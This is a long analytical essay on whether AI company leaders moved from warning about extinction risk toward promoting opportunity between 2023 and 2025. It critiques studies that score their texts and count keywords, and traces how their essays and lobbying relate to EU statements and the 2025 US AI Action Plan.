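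In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg complains that AI developers' own talk is "so filled with doom", but he also discusses existential risk at length. His solution is a balance of power, in which many AI agents serving different people would hold each other in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. By this reasoning, the most dangerous thing a developer can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

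Zuckerberg's argument also depends on alignment, because it only works if each agent serves its user. He reasons that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people do adopt them, developers will by definition have solved the problem. But people can widely adopt a system that isn't aligned. Billions use social media feeds, which were Altman's example of misaligned AI in *The Gentle Singularity*. Zuckerberg himself acknowledges another difficulty, that a self-improving system might get a hundred times more intelligence from the same electricity and outweigh all the others combined. He wants companies to prevent this by building enough computing power to stay competitive while devoting most of it to people's own goals.

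Zuckerberg and Hassabis gave opposite advice on testing within weeks of each other. Hassabis wanted up to 30 days for review before a release, while Zuckerberg warned that even a month's delay could put American leadership at risk. Zuckerberg proposed that companies give the government unfinished models during training and provide engineers to help secure critical systems. He also wanted power plants and data centres built faster, export controls on chips continued, and new drugs approved more quickly.

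### The six leaders compared

The table compares the leaders' positions in 2025 with what they had said in 2023 or earlier. It leaves out their essays of 2026.

| Leader | Signed in 2023 | Main frame in 2025 | Policy ask in 2025 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes | Opportunity in essays, competition in the Senate | Infrastructure, light regulation, no government approval of models | Tone and policy ask |
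| Amodei | Yes | Safety and competition | Export controls, enforced transparency, outside evaluation | Tone, and part of his policy ask |
| Hassabis | Yes | Safety, alongside talk of abundance | International rules, "smart, adaptable regulation" | Neither |
| Suleyman | Yes | Opportunity, on condition of safety | Norms, laws and coordination, with no details | Neither, though his ask became vaguer |
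| Pichai | No | Opportunity | Investment, adoption, existing laws, aligned rules | Tone |
| Zuckerberg | No | Opportunity, as personal freedom | None in his essay | Neither |

Three of the six leaders changed their tone, and two of those three also changed their policy requests. The other three changed neither. Suleyman is the hardest to place because his requests grew vaguer. If that counts as a change, three leaders changed their requests and only two changed neither tone nor requests.

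Altman is therefore not representative of the other company leaders who signed the 2023 statement. Of the four, only he came to speak against government approval of powerful models, and the other three were still describing catastrophic dangers in 2025 in much the same terms as before. Pichai, who gave the Paris summit its best-known optimistic line, had never signed the statement.

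## What do measurements of the leaders' texts show?

Counting by fixed rules leaves less room to pick quotations that suit a story than comparing speeches by reading them. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) applied such rules to 14 texts by seven technology executives and investors, including Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Suleyman. He found that most of the seven had become more enthusiastic about technology and more one-sided. His scores capture real differences between texts, but his sample is too small and mixed to show that company leaders changed as a group between 2023 and 2025. A separate count of OpenAI's vocabulary supports the narrower conclusion that the company used the word "safety" more than ever in 2024, the year Altman published an essay that doesn't contain it.

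### How the scores work

Pérez-Urbina, of the University of Cambridge, looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology's power to solve complicated social problems. He coded each text sentence by sentence. Twelve codes mark expressions of the doctrine, such as promising a near-utopian future, calling technology the main engine of progress, or treating a social issue as a technical problem. Each has an opposite code for sentences that contradict it. Ten more codes describe how a writer handles a worry about AI, such as by admitting it, proposing a remedy, arguing that the benefits justify the risk, or dismissing it as fear-mongering.

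To get from codes to scores, Pérez-Urbina counted how often each code occurs per 1,000 words and gave double weight to those he considered most central or most forceful. He then added up the pro-technology codes and the critical codes separately, and combined the two totals in two ways:

- **adherence** = pro-technology total − critical total
- **balance** = smaller total ÷ sum of both totals

For example, a text with a pro-technology total of 10 and a critical total of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. Balance ranges from 0 for an entirely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

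The weights can produce odd scores. Admitting a risk adds one point to the critical side and proposing a law adds two, but proposing a technical remedy adds two points to the pro-technology side. A leader who warns that AI might deceive its makers and calls for research into detecting the deception therefore scores as slightly enthusiastic. Much alignment research is a technical remedy of this kind, so someone who worried only about misaligned AI could score as a believer in the doctrine.

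Adherence also combines the risk a leader claims, his tone and the policies he asks for into a single number. It therefore rises if he stops asking for licences, but also if he asks for the same licences and adds a page about curing cancer.

### Which scores rose

The average adherence was 13.37, which is moderately pro-technology, but scores ranged from about −23 to 55. *The Intelligence Age* scored highest, and Amodei's remarks at the Bletchley summit were at the critical end. Few readers would dispute that order, which is some evidence that the scores measure something real. Pérez-Urbina put *Machines of Loving Grace* in a milder category he calls "benign techno-optimism". Texts in this category make large promises, but they also deny that technology brings progress by itself and propose remedies other than more technology.

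He scored two texts by each author:

| Author | Earlier text | Later text | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Op-ed, July 2024 | Essay, September 2024 | Rose from 9.51 to 55.15 |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Summit remarks, November 2023 | Essay, October 2024 | Rose |
| Marc Andreessen (investor) | Essay, June 2023 | Manifesto, October 2023 | Rose |
| Vinod Khosla (investor) | Article, September 2017 | Essay, September 2024 | Rose from −0.94 to 32.38 |
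| Pichai (Google) | Op-ed, January 2020 | Paris speech, February 2025 | Rose from −6.35 to 28.83 |
| Suleyman (Microsoft AI) | Book, September 2023 | Article, January 2024 | Fell |
| Hemant Taneja (investor) | Book, March 2018 | Book, January 2022 | Did not rise |

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, and four of those five also became less balanced. The exception was probably Amodei. His summit remarks were one-sidedly critical, so a more hopeful essay would have been more balanced. Suleyman was the only author whose score fell after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, which fits his continued warnings in 2025.

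The totals behind the published scores, recovered with a little algebra, show that Altman and Pichai both became more hopeful, but only Pichai became much less critical. Altman's pro-technology total rose from about 17 in his op-ed to about 61 in his essay, while his critical total hardly changed, from about 7 to 6. Pichai's pro-technology total rose from about 20 to 37, and his critical total fell from about 26 to 8. Part of that fall must come from the subject, since his 2020 op-ed was about why governments should regulate AI.

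Pérez-Urbina found that in 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledges a risk and then answers it in a pro-technology way, such as by proposing a technical fix or arguing that the benefits outweigh the risk. In the remaining text, his manifesto, Andreessen acknowledges no risk. Pérez-Urbina considers this pattern "insidious" because readers who see their worries taken seriously may accept the technical answer as common sense.

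That description fits some of these texts. Altman's remark that deep learning works and that "we" will solve the remaining problems matches it almost exactly. But the 13 also include Amodei's Bletchley remarks, in which he described rules that would make his own company stop training a model. If every text that admits a risk follows the pattern, from the most critical to the most enthusiastic, the pattern doesn't distinguish serious warnings from token ones. It also can't show a change over time, because it was already present in 2017.

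### What seven pairs of texts can prove

If nothing had changed, each author's later text would be as likely to score higher as lower, and the number of rises among the seven authors would behave like the number of heads in seven coin tosses. Of the 128 possible outcomes, 21 have exactly five heads, seven have six and one has seven. Five or more rises would therefore occur by chance 29 times in 128, or about 23 percent of the time. Six or more would occur about 6 percent of the time. With so few authors, only a rise by all seven would be strong evidence on this test.

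The coin-toss test doesn't measure the size of the changes, and three of them were very large. Pichai's score rose by 35 points and Khosla's by 33, when the standard deviation across all 14 texts was about 22. Altman's score rose the most, by 46 points, but it did so in two months. He is unlikely to have changed his view of technology that much between July and September 2024. The July text was a newspaper op-ed about authoritarian rivals, and the September text was an essay about the future on his own website. If writing for a different occasion can raise one author's score by 46 points, a 35-point rise over five years is weak evidence of a change of mind. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect a text's purpose, audience and venue.

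His method of selecting texts makes this problem worse. From an initial pool of 32, he chose each author's pair to be of different types where possible, such as a book chapter and an op-ed. This is a sensible way to show the range of an author's writing, but it makes change over time hard to measure because the type of text changes along with the date. One of Amodei's texts explains a safety policy to governments and the other describes what AI could do if everything goes right, so his score would have risen even if he had written both in the same week.

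The dates of the texts also make it hard to show a change over time. Pérez-Urbina reports a general increase in pro-technology language after ChatGPT's launch, but only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before it and one from after. He points out that four of the five texts with the most utopian language appeared after the launch, as did four of the five that most often marginalise concerns. But ten of the 14 texts appeared after the launch, so five drawn at random would include at least four of the later ones about 55 percent of the time. The five texts that score highest for treating complex problems as having a single fix all appeared after the launch, which would happen by chance about one time in eight.

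The study does not compare 2023 with 2025 for any leader who signed the extinction statement. Both of Altman's texts date from 2024, Amodei's are from 2023 and 2024, and Suleyman's are four months apart. Hassabis had published nothing long enough to qualify. The only text from 2025 is the Paris speech by Pichai, who never signed the statement. A better comparison was available for Altman at least, since *Planning for AGI and Beyond* and *Three Observations* are both company or personal posts of the required length, published two years apart.

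Pérez-Urbina also defined an "AI executive elite" of 19 people and found that 18 of them had not signed the pause letter of March 2023. He took this as a sign that they diverged from the safety discourse of the time. But five of the 18 (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman and Kevin Scott) signed the extinction statement about two months later, and someone can refuse to support a pause while still thinking the danger is grave.

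Pérez-Urbina is less careful about causes in his discussion than in his method. He writes that he is studying public positions, not private motives, and that he doesn't measure the texts' effects on society. But he concludes that the executives' discourse is "a strategic intervention" that helps to legitimise and accelerate their visions of AI. Calling the discourse strategic is a claim about motive, and saying that it accelerates anything is a claim about effect. Both claims may be true, but the scores don't support either, so they can't show whether the abundance essays helped drive the turn.

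### OpenAI's changing vocabulary

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted keywords in 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted variants such as "safe", "safety" and "safely" as one word.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
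| alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| ethics | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

They describe a fivefold spike in safety language in 2023 and 2024, but their yearly figures show a larger increase, to six times the 2022 level in 2023 and nearly eleven times in 2024. These are raw counts, so the increase may partly reflect companies publishing more text.

Comparing the frequencies of different words partly avoids this problem. In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" almost as often as "safe", but by 2024 it used "safe" 17 times as often. The ratio of "risk" to "safe" stayed roughly constant. "Governance" was most frequent in 2023, when Altman and his co-founders published *Governance of superintelligence*. It then became rarer even as "safe" became more common. The counts for "governance" are small enough that a few long posts could account for them, but the decline fits Altman's retreat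 from licensing.

The words used with "safety" also changed. In 2019 it often occurred in the name of Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for training AI systems. From 2020 to 2022 it appeared in phrases such as "safety bounty" and "safety incident". In 2023 and 2024 it appeared in "safety risk" and in the name of a safety and security committee, and by mid-2025 typical phrases were "safety check" and "safety testing". Wilfley and colleagues conclude that the word had become a "procedural proxy", a sign that the company had followed a process of testing and compliance. They also found that OpenAI's website filed the post *Planning for AGI and Beyond* under "Safety & Alignment" in 2023 and later only under "Safety".

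This helps explain why Altman's essays and his company's publications could seem to describe different dangers. Safety remained in the company's public language, but it had become a subject for test reports and committees, while Altman's essays described the benefits AI could bring. At the rate of the first seven months, "safe" would have appeared about 550 times in 2025, the year of the Paris summit. That is a fifth fewer uses than in 2024 but still far more than in 2023.

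Wilfley and colleagues draw the harsher conclusion that OpenAI was engaged in ethics-washing, the use of moral language to protect a reputation without accepting real constraints. Only 16 of the 424 articles contain "ethics" or a related word, and most of those use it once in passing. The rarity of the word is weak evidence for this charge, because testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon is an ethical precaution whatever the company calls it. Establishing ethics-washing would require comparing what OpenAI wrote with what it did, which they leave to future research.

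Their figures also show how word counts can mislead. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017, more than in any later year, but mostly as a term from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, in which a "policy" is the rule a system follows to choose its next action. The high count therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was once preoccupied with government.

### Podcasts, legislatures and the press

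Company leaders say much that doesn't appear in their long written texts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract the conclusions that guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast reached about AI's risks and effects between April 2018 and March 2026. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Guests were more optimistic about jobs, with 66 optimistic conclusions and 36 pessimistic ones. These totals combine eight years and guests from many professions, so they can't show whether company heads became more optimistic.

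The most useful part of Koçak and colleagues' work is their method for identifying what people disagree about, which breaks each argument into premises and sorts them into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned forecasts or causes, such as how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Only 11 percent concerned values. This fits Amodei's remark to Fridman that expectations about the speed of AI divide people more than their general attitude does. It also suggests a way to test whether a leader has changed his mind, since a real change should alter the forecasts or causal claims in his later arguments as well as the wording.

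The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the pause letter, judged without counting anything that Altman's communications had become "slightly more optimistic" over time (*Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement*, 2025). Its list of his statements starts in 2015, when he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so it had no reason to make the change sound small, yet "slightly" suggests a much smaller change than a jump from 9.51 to 55.15.

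The competition frame was common in Congress before the turn. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the assumptions that senators and industry witnesses shared. Witnesses often presented AI as a contest between countries, and Altman linked American values with AI development by talking about small businesses. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) says that the race with China had become Congress's dominant concern by mid-2025, whereas the debate two years earlier had been "far more fear-based". Both accounts can be right if an already familiar theme became more prominent. But neither counts the same frames in both periods, so they don't establish how large the shift was.

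American states' reports on AI show a similar preference for benefits, though the data cover only one moment. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed all 18 published reports by state AI committees and scored how deeply each discussed benefits and risks in different parts of the economy. The committees consistently discussed benefits in more depth, and what they wrote about risks tended to be brief and vague. This might be because the opportunity frame had spread beyond Washington, or it might equally be how legislators usually write about a new industry. It is unclear which, because no one has scored comparable reports from before the turn.

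While governments and a few AI developers turned from safety to opportunity, businesses in general wrote about AI risk more often. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tracks what companies write about AI in their annual reports. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 4.8 percent in 2022 and 41.2 percent (643 of 1,561) in 2025, the year of the Paris summit. Annual reports tell investors what might hurt the business, which is very different from warning about extinction.

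Studies of the press are larger but mostly stop too early. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analyzed millions of news articles and social media posts by computer and interviewed 57 people who work in AI. They found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up was one of the main debates through which people make sense of the technology. Their data run from 2018 to 2024, ending before Paris. They also describe earlier research on 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing worry about losing control of AI alongside growing hope for its benefits in areas such as health care. Because hope and fear can rise together, a measure that subtracts one from the other, as adherence does, may show no change when both have grown.

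In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek et al. (2026) coded 208 articles from three leading American newspapers, but they deliberately chose a single year, so their study cannot show a trend. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts reports of harm into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. This can show which harms attract attention, but not whether journalists have come to see AI mainly as a danger or an opportunity.

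### What a better study would measure

A study designed to detect the turn would start with the people who signed the extinction statement and compare similar texts by each person from different years, such as Altman's Senate testimonies of 2023 and 2025 or Hassabis's interviews around the Bletchley and Paris summits. Because there are so few company heads, researchers would need many texts from each one to estimate how much a leader's language normally varies between occasions. They could then test whether the difference between years is larger than that.

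The study would also need separate scores for claimed risk, tone and policy requests. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), an analysis of 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, does part of this. It rates whether a text's tone is enthusiastic, practical or cautious, and separately rates how strongly the text presents AI as a driver of development. For policy requests, a simple scale might be enough, running from no request through voluntary promises, compulsory disclosure and compulsory tests to government approval before release. Altman would drop a long way on this scale between his two Senate appearances. Amodei would drop a step or two by early 2025 and climb back in 2026, regardless of how cheerful he sounded.

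A single text often contains several frames, so measuring them takes more than one scale. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score policy proposals on five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They publish the rules and weights behind each score so that readers can see exactly where they disagree. They caution that commercial language models' answers vary with the model and the wording of the request. Researchers who use such models to score thousands of speeches would still have to check a sample by hand, preferably with two people working independently and without knowing who wrote each text or when.

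To find out who influenced whom, the researchers would have to score ministers' speeches and official documents on the same scales and record the date of each. They would also have to include texts from well after the Paris summit, since leaders have kept changing their language. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) reports that by August 2026, chief executives who had once boasted of how many workers AI could replace were growing more careful about linking it to job cuts.

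## Did officials take their language or policies from company leaders?

Officials did take some things from company leaders, and a few cases are documented. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in 2023, and in 2025 the European Commission named Altman and Amodei among the sources for a forecast she had made. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes many measures that OpenAI and Anthropic had requested in writing, but the Trump administration was already committed to most of them. Borrowings from the abundance essays themselves are much harder to find in official texts.

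### The order of events

| Date | Governments and parties | Company heads |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | France's national AI commission reports | |
| 21 May 2024 | The Seoul declaration gives the next summit's name as the "AI Action Summit" | |
| July 2024 | The Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's AI order; British ministers commission an AI opportunities plan | Altman's op-ed on authoritarian control of AI |
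| September 2024 | Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness | *The Intelligence Age* |
| October 2024 | | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| November 2024 | Trump wins the US election | |
| 13 January 2025 | Britain publishes its plan | OpenAI publishes its Economic Blueprint |
| 20–23 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order and calls for an AI action plan | Altman announces Stargate with Trump |
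| 6–11 February 2025 | Washington asks for comments on its plan; the Paris summit | *Three Observations* |
| March 2025 | | Anthropic and OpenAI send in their requests |
| 20 May 2025 | Von der Leyen forecasts near-human AI reasoning for 2026 | |
| June–July 2025 | The US AI Action Plan (23 July) | *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June); *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July) |

Several of these decisions, including the choice of name for the French summit, were made too early for an abundance essay to have caused them. The Republican promise to repeal Biden's order mattered more than the summit's name, because Trump kept that promise on his first day in office. In Europe, the case for growth came from reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. According to the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, both reports called for far-reaching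 changes to reverse the EU's relative decline. Draghi's proposals included an additional €800 billion a year in public and private investment.

These dates make it less likely that the essays influenced officials, but not that the leaders did. Altman had been promising abundance in print since February 2023 and talking to legislators since at least May of that year, so he could have influenced a party platform or a summit organiser long before he wrote *The Intelligence Age*.

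The turn was also far from complete when the essays appeared. In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) described frontier AI regulation as "now government policy in the USA, China, the EU and the UK". American developers had to notify the government before a very large training run and share the results of their safety tests. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, sketched how such duties might grow into government approval before training and again before release. Four months later Trump revoked the order behind the American rules. Any influence the essays had must therefore have been on what came afterwards, such as the speeches in Paris and the Action Plan.

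### Von der Leyen's sources

Von der Leyen cited the warning by "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" about the risk of extinction in her September 2023 State of the Union speech (ANSA, 2023). She used it to argue for a global panel on AI like the IPCC. This is uptake in the strict sense, since she repeated the words of a recent text and attributed them. But hundreds of academics had signed that text along with Altman and Amodei, so she wasn't necessarily deferring to the companies.

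AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that the companies still benefited. Earlier official documents, such as one from the US government in 2016 and one from the Commission in 2021, did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. Von der Leyen praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments after quoting the warning, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. But the timing doesn't show that the quotation was connected to her push to weaken the law, and fear of extinction would be an odd reason to weaken it.

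Von der Leyen also borrowed a claim about how fast AI was advancing. At a conference on the EU budget on 20 May 2025, she said that when officials negotiated the current budget they had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind this remark. About three months later the Commission replied that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission named four experts: Bengio, Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. It also supplied quotations, according to Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025).

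This is the best evidence that a company leader's claim reached a head of government or her equivalent, but neither L'Indipendente nor Combs identifies the texts, which could have been essays, interviews or speeches. The date fits Amodei's forecasts, but he had made them in several places. The Irish group also complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used generative AI to write its reply, citing a link in the reply that pointed to an address associated with ChatGPT. If the group is right, somebody may have used a chatbot months later to find the four names to cite, and von der Leyen's speechwriter may have used other sources or none.

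More than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the remark, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, and the number soon passed 200. They objected that the company heads' claims were marketing. Three of the four men on the list profit from high expectations of AI, but the fourth, Bengio, doesn't run an AI company and had been urging governments to take the dangers more seriously. People who want rules and people who want investment can both use a prediction of rapid AI progress to support their case, so repeating one doesn't by itself show that an official has adopted the opportunity frame.

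A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI within a year, only pointing out that progress had outpaced older forecasts and that planning had to stay flexible. This is hard to reconcile with what von der Leyen said, but it does explain her purpose in using the forecast, which was to argue about how to plan a budget.

Two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), think officials borrowed more heavily from company leaders. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, they quote the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission says it expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also object to the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The sentence about AGI resembles what Altman and Amodei write. But Draghi had already asked for far more investment to make Europe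 more competitive, and a government can want data centres without believing that AGI is near.

Similar wording is weak evidence of borrowing when the idea is common. Reuters reported that von der Leyen said "We test planes before flying them" at a June 2026 lunch with G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies. Amodei had made the same comparison to the US Senate three years earlier. But people often cite aviation as a model of safety regulation, so she may not have got the comparison from him.

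### How the essays reached the White House

The companies themselves sent their leaders' essays to the US government to support their requests. OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), in the final week of Biden's presidency (Nover, 2025). It links to *The Intelligence Age* twice and paraphrases the essay's promise that AI will help our children do things we can't. The essay contained no requests to government, but the Blueprint has a long list, from faster permits to federal guarantees for data centres.

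Its main argument is an analogy with cars. Britain had some of the first cars, but an 1865 law required someone to walk ahead of each one with a red flag and limited its speed to four miles an hour. American officials built roads instead, and the industry flourished in America. In 2023, Amodei had used cars to make nearly the opposite point, as an example of products that have to pass safety tests.

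On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what its AI action plan should contain, according to CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. Anthropic (2025) answered on 6 March. It referred officials to *Machines of Loving Grace*, repeated the essay's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and wrote that such AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. OpenAI (2025) answered a week later. It cited *The Intelligence Age* again and repeated the claim from *Three Observations* that the cost of AI falls tenfold each year.

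The companies borrowed language from the government in the same documents. OpenAI's document begins with a quotation from Trump's January order about America's "global dominance", and its first sentence quotes Vance's speech in Paris. Anthropic also wrote of strengthening "America's dominance", although Amodei's essay had called for a coalition of democracies.

OpenAI seems to have credited the administration with an idea that OpenAI had proposed itself. In January it proposed that the government promise to buy computing capacity and help data-centre builders borrow on better terms. In March it listed much the same measures among "the solutions already proposed by this Administration". Officials may have taken up the idea after January, or OpenAI may have given them credit out of tact. We can't tell from the documents alone who influenced whom.

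*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on AI rules, found that over half of all commenters cited themselves and that businesses most often referred to their own research. But industry commenters cited less evidence overall than most other groups. The study therefore questions whether the industry as a whole captures regulators through superior information, and places the risk in a few organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence. OpenAI cited its own survey of how students use ChatGPT, and Anthropic cited its own tests of whether Claude could help develop biological weapons. Officials may have few other sources of information about what frontier models can do.

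### Requests and results

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump about achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its three chapters, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), cover innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. They don't quote Altman or Amodei, and they never mention AGI or superintelligence, the subject of both men's essays.

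The companies' requests did better. The table sets the main ones from the Blueprint and the March submissions against the plan.

| Request | Who asked | In the plan? | Did the administration already hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres and power | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Much wider use of AI in government | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Export of American AI to friendly countries | OpenAI | Yes | Yes, as Vance had said in Paris |
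| Tighter control of chip exports | Anthropic | Yes, mainly through enforcement | Broadly; some controls date from Trump's first term |
| A federal institute that works with developers on testing | Both | Yes, under a new name | Unclear before June 2025 |
| Better data on AI and jobs | Anthropic | Yes | In part |
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI | In part | In part |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI | No | |
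| Federal guarantees and purchases to finance data centres | OpenAI | No | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | No figure | |
| A ban on selling H20 chips to China | Anthropic | No | No, it had just allowed sales |
| A common standard for disclosing safety tests | Anthropic | No | |

Some of the plan's recommendations closely match the companies' proposals. OpenAI had suggested new "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole types of project from detailed environmental review, and the plan's first recommendation on infrastructure is to create them for data centres. Anthropic wanted the government to use federal property for data centres and the power plants that supply them, and the plan includes the same proposal. OpenAI wanted officials to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and under the plan they are to look for backdoors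 and "malign foreign influence".

None of these matches proves that officials copied a company. Biden had already ordered agencies to offer federal sites for AI data centres in January 2025, and "malign influence" is a stock phrase in national security. The plan lists environmental rules that Trump had changed since taking office. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte found in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) that the plan mirrors many of Trump's existing aims, including deregulation and American manufacturing. Other organisations may have made the same requests. Just Security names think tanks, news publishers and a business lobby among those who commented.

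A missing citation doesn't show that officials ignored a company. OpenAI's submission, for example, includes a notice allowing the government to reuse its contents in the plan "without attribution".

The testing institute is a more revealing case because the administration's intentions for the institute were unclear until it renamed it in June. In March Anthropic asked the government to preserve it, and OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single point of contact for companies. In July the plan put it in charge of evaluating frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The companies may have helped to save it, though national security officials had their own reasons to want it. If the companies did change the government's mind, they did so to protect a body that Biden's administration had created for safety.

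The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint body, described its work in *FMF Response* (2025) as managing the most significant risks to security and public safety. The companies could therefore press for safety through the forum while pressing for growth under their own names.

On the day of the plan's release, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. Some of the matches it listed are loose. For example, it listed the plan's public inquiry into federal rules that hinder AI innovation, but Anthropic had asked only for the removal of barriers to using AI inside federal agencies. It also praised the plan's support for research into how AI models work and how to control them, which neither company had requested in March.

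Anthropic also regretted that the plan did not do more to make leading developers report publicly on their safety tests, and it objected to the government's recent decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Amodei had argued in a January essay that such export controls were vital, and he had made the same case to officials, but he lost. The decision benefited Nvidia. *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of praise that the White House published the day after Anthropic's response, opens with Huang, Nvidia's head, calling President Trump America's "unique advantage".

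OpenAI and Anthropic wanted different things on state AI laws. OpenAI proposed exempting developers from state rules on frontier models if they worked voluntarily with the federal government, and acknowledged that this would take an act of Congress. Anthropic preferred one national standard but opposed stopping the states from acting if Washington did not. In its AI Action Plan, the White House threatens to limit some federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules but promises not to interfere with "prudent" laws. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, called this another attempt to stop states from regulating AI. On that reading, the plan is closer to OpenAI's position than to Anthropic's.

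Other parts of the plan came from neither company. Under the plan, officials are to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk, and to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". In Paris, Vance had already complained about such bias.

### Stargate, private meetings and personnel

Company leaders had more direct ways to influence governments than essays. On 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with a planned capacity of 10 gigawatts. The plans let Trump announce jobs and construction in his first week, before the buildings were finished. That October, OpenAI (2025) told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that the project's first six sites would account for nearly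 seven gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years.

The influence of *The Intelligence Age* is hard to separate from that of Stargate. The essay's practical message was that the world needed far more computing power, and four months later its author offered to build some of it in the United States through Stargate. If Trump's officials then talked about abundance and infrastructure, they might have been persuaded by the essay, by the promised investment, or by neither.

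Private meetings also took place in Paris. OpenAI's executives said that government leaders there asked more about data centres than about safety. Altman contrasted Paris with Bletchley and Seoul, telling Axios, "It seems like very different energy." He said people were excited and thought "maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe."

The executives had an unrepresentative view of governments, because a minister who meets a company that builds data centres will naturally ask about data centres and may discuss safety with somebody else. OpenAI had also encouraged a focus on growth by inviting policymakers to discuss it at its "AI Economics" events in Paris, with more to follow in London and Brussels. Still, Macron was publicly courting data-centre investors that same week, so at least some of the demand came from governments.

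Members of Congress had also chosen their language before company heads spoke to them. Senator Cruz opened the May 2025 hearing at which Altman rejected government approval of models by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", according to Lima-Strong's transcript.

People also move between companies and government. Michael Kratsios, who headed the White House office that collected the comments, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. But Tech Policy Press' *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* also records that he worked on technology policy in Trump's first administration before joining the company. He may have brought the industry's views into government or returned with views he already held.

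### Separating the essays from the lobbying

If an essay had its own influence on officials, an official text should contain an idea or phrase peculiar to it. The Action Plan contains none of the essays' distinctive ideas or phrases, such as Altman's "Intelligence Age" and universal "compute budget", or Amodei's country of geniuses. The closest it comes is a sentence saying that AI will unlock "nearly limitless potential in biology", including cures for new diseases. That could summarize Amodei's pages on medicine, but many other people were predicting the same thing.

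Anthropic's submission allows a rough test of whether an essay influenced policy, because the company offered the same one in support of all its requests and the results varied widely. The administration agreed to build more power plants, which it already wanted to do. It refused to keep the H20 chip from China. Doing so would have meant reversing a decision it had just made. The essay can't explain why one request succeeded and the other failed, but the government's existing preferences explain it fairly well. At most, the essay may have made officials more confident in a policy they already favoured.

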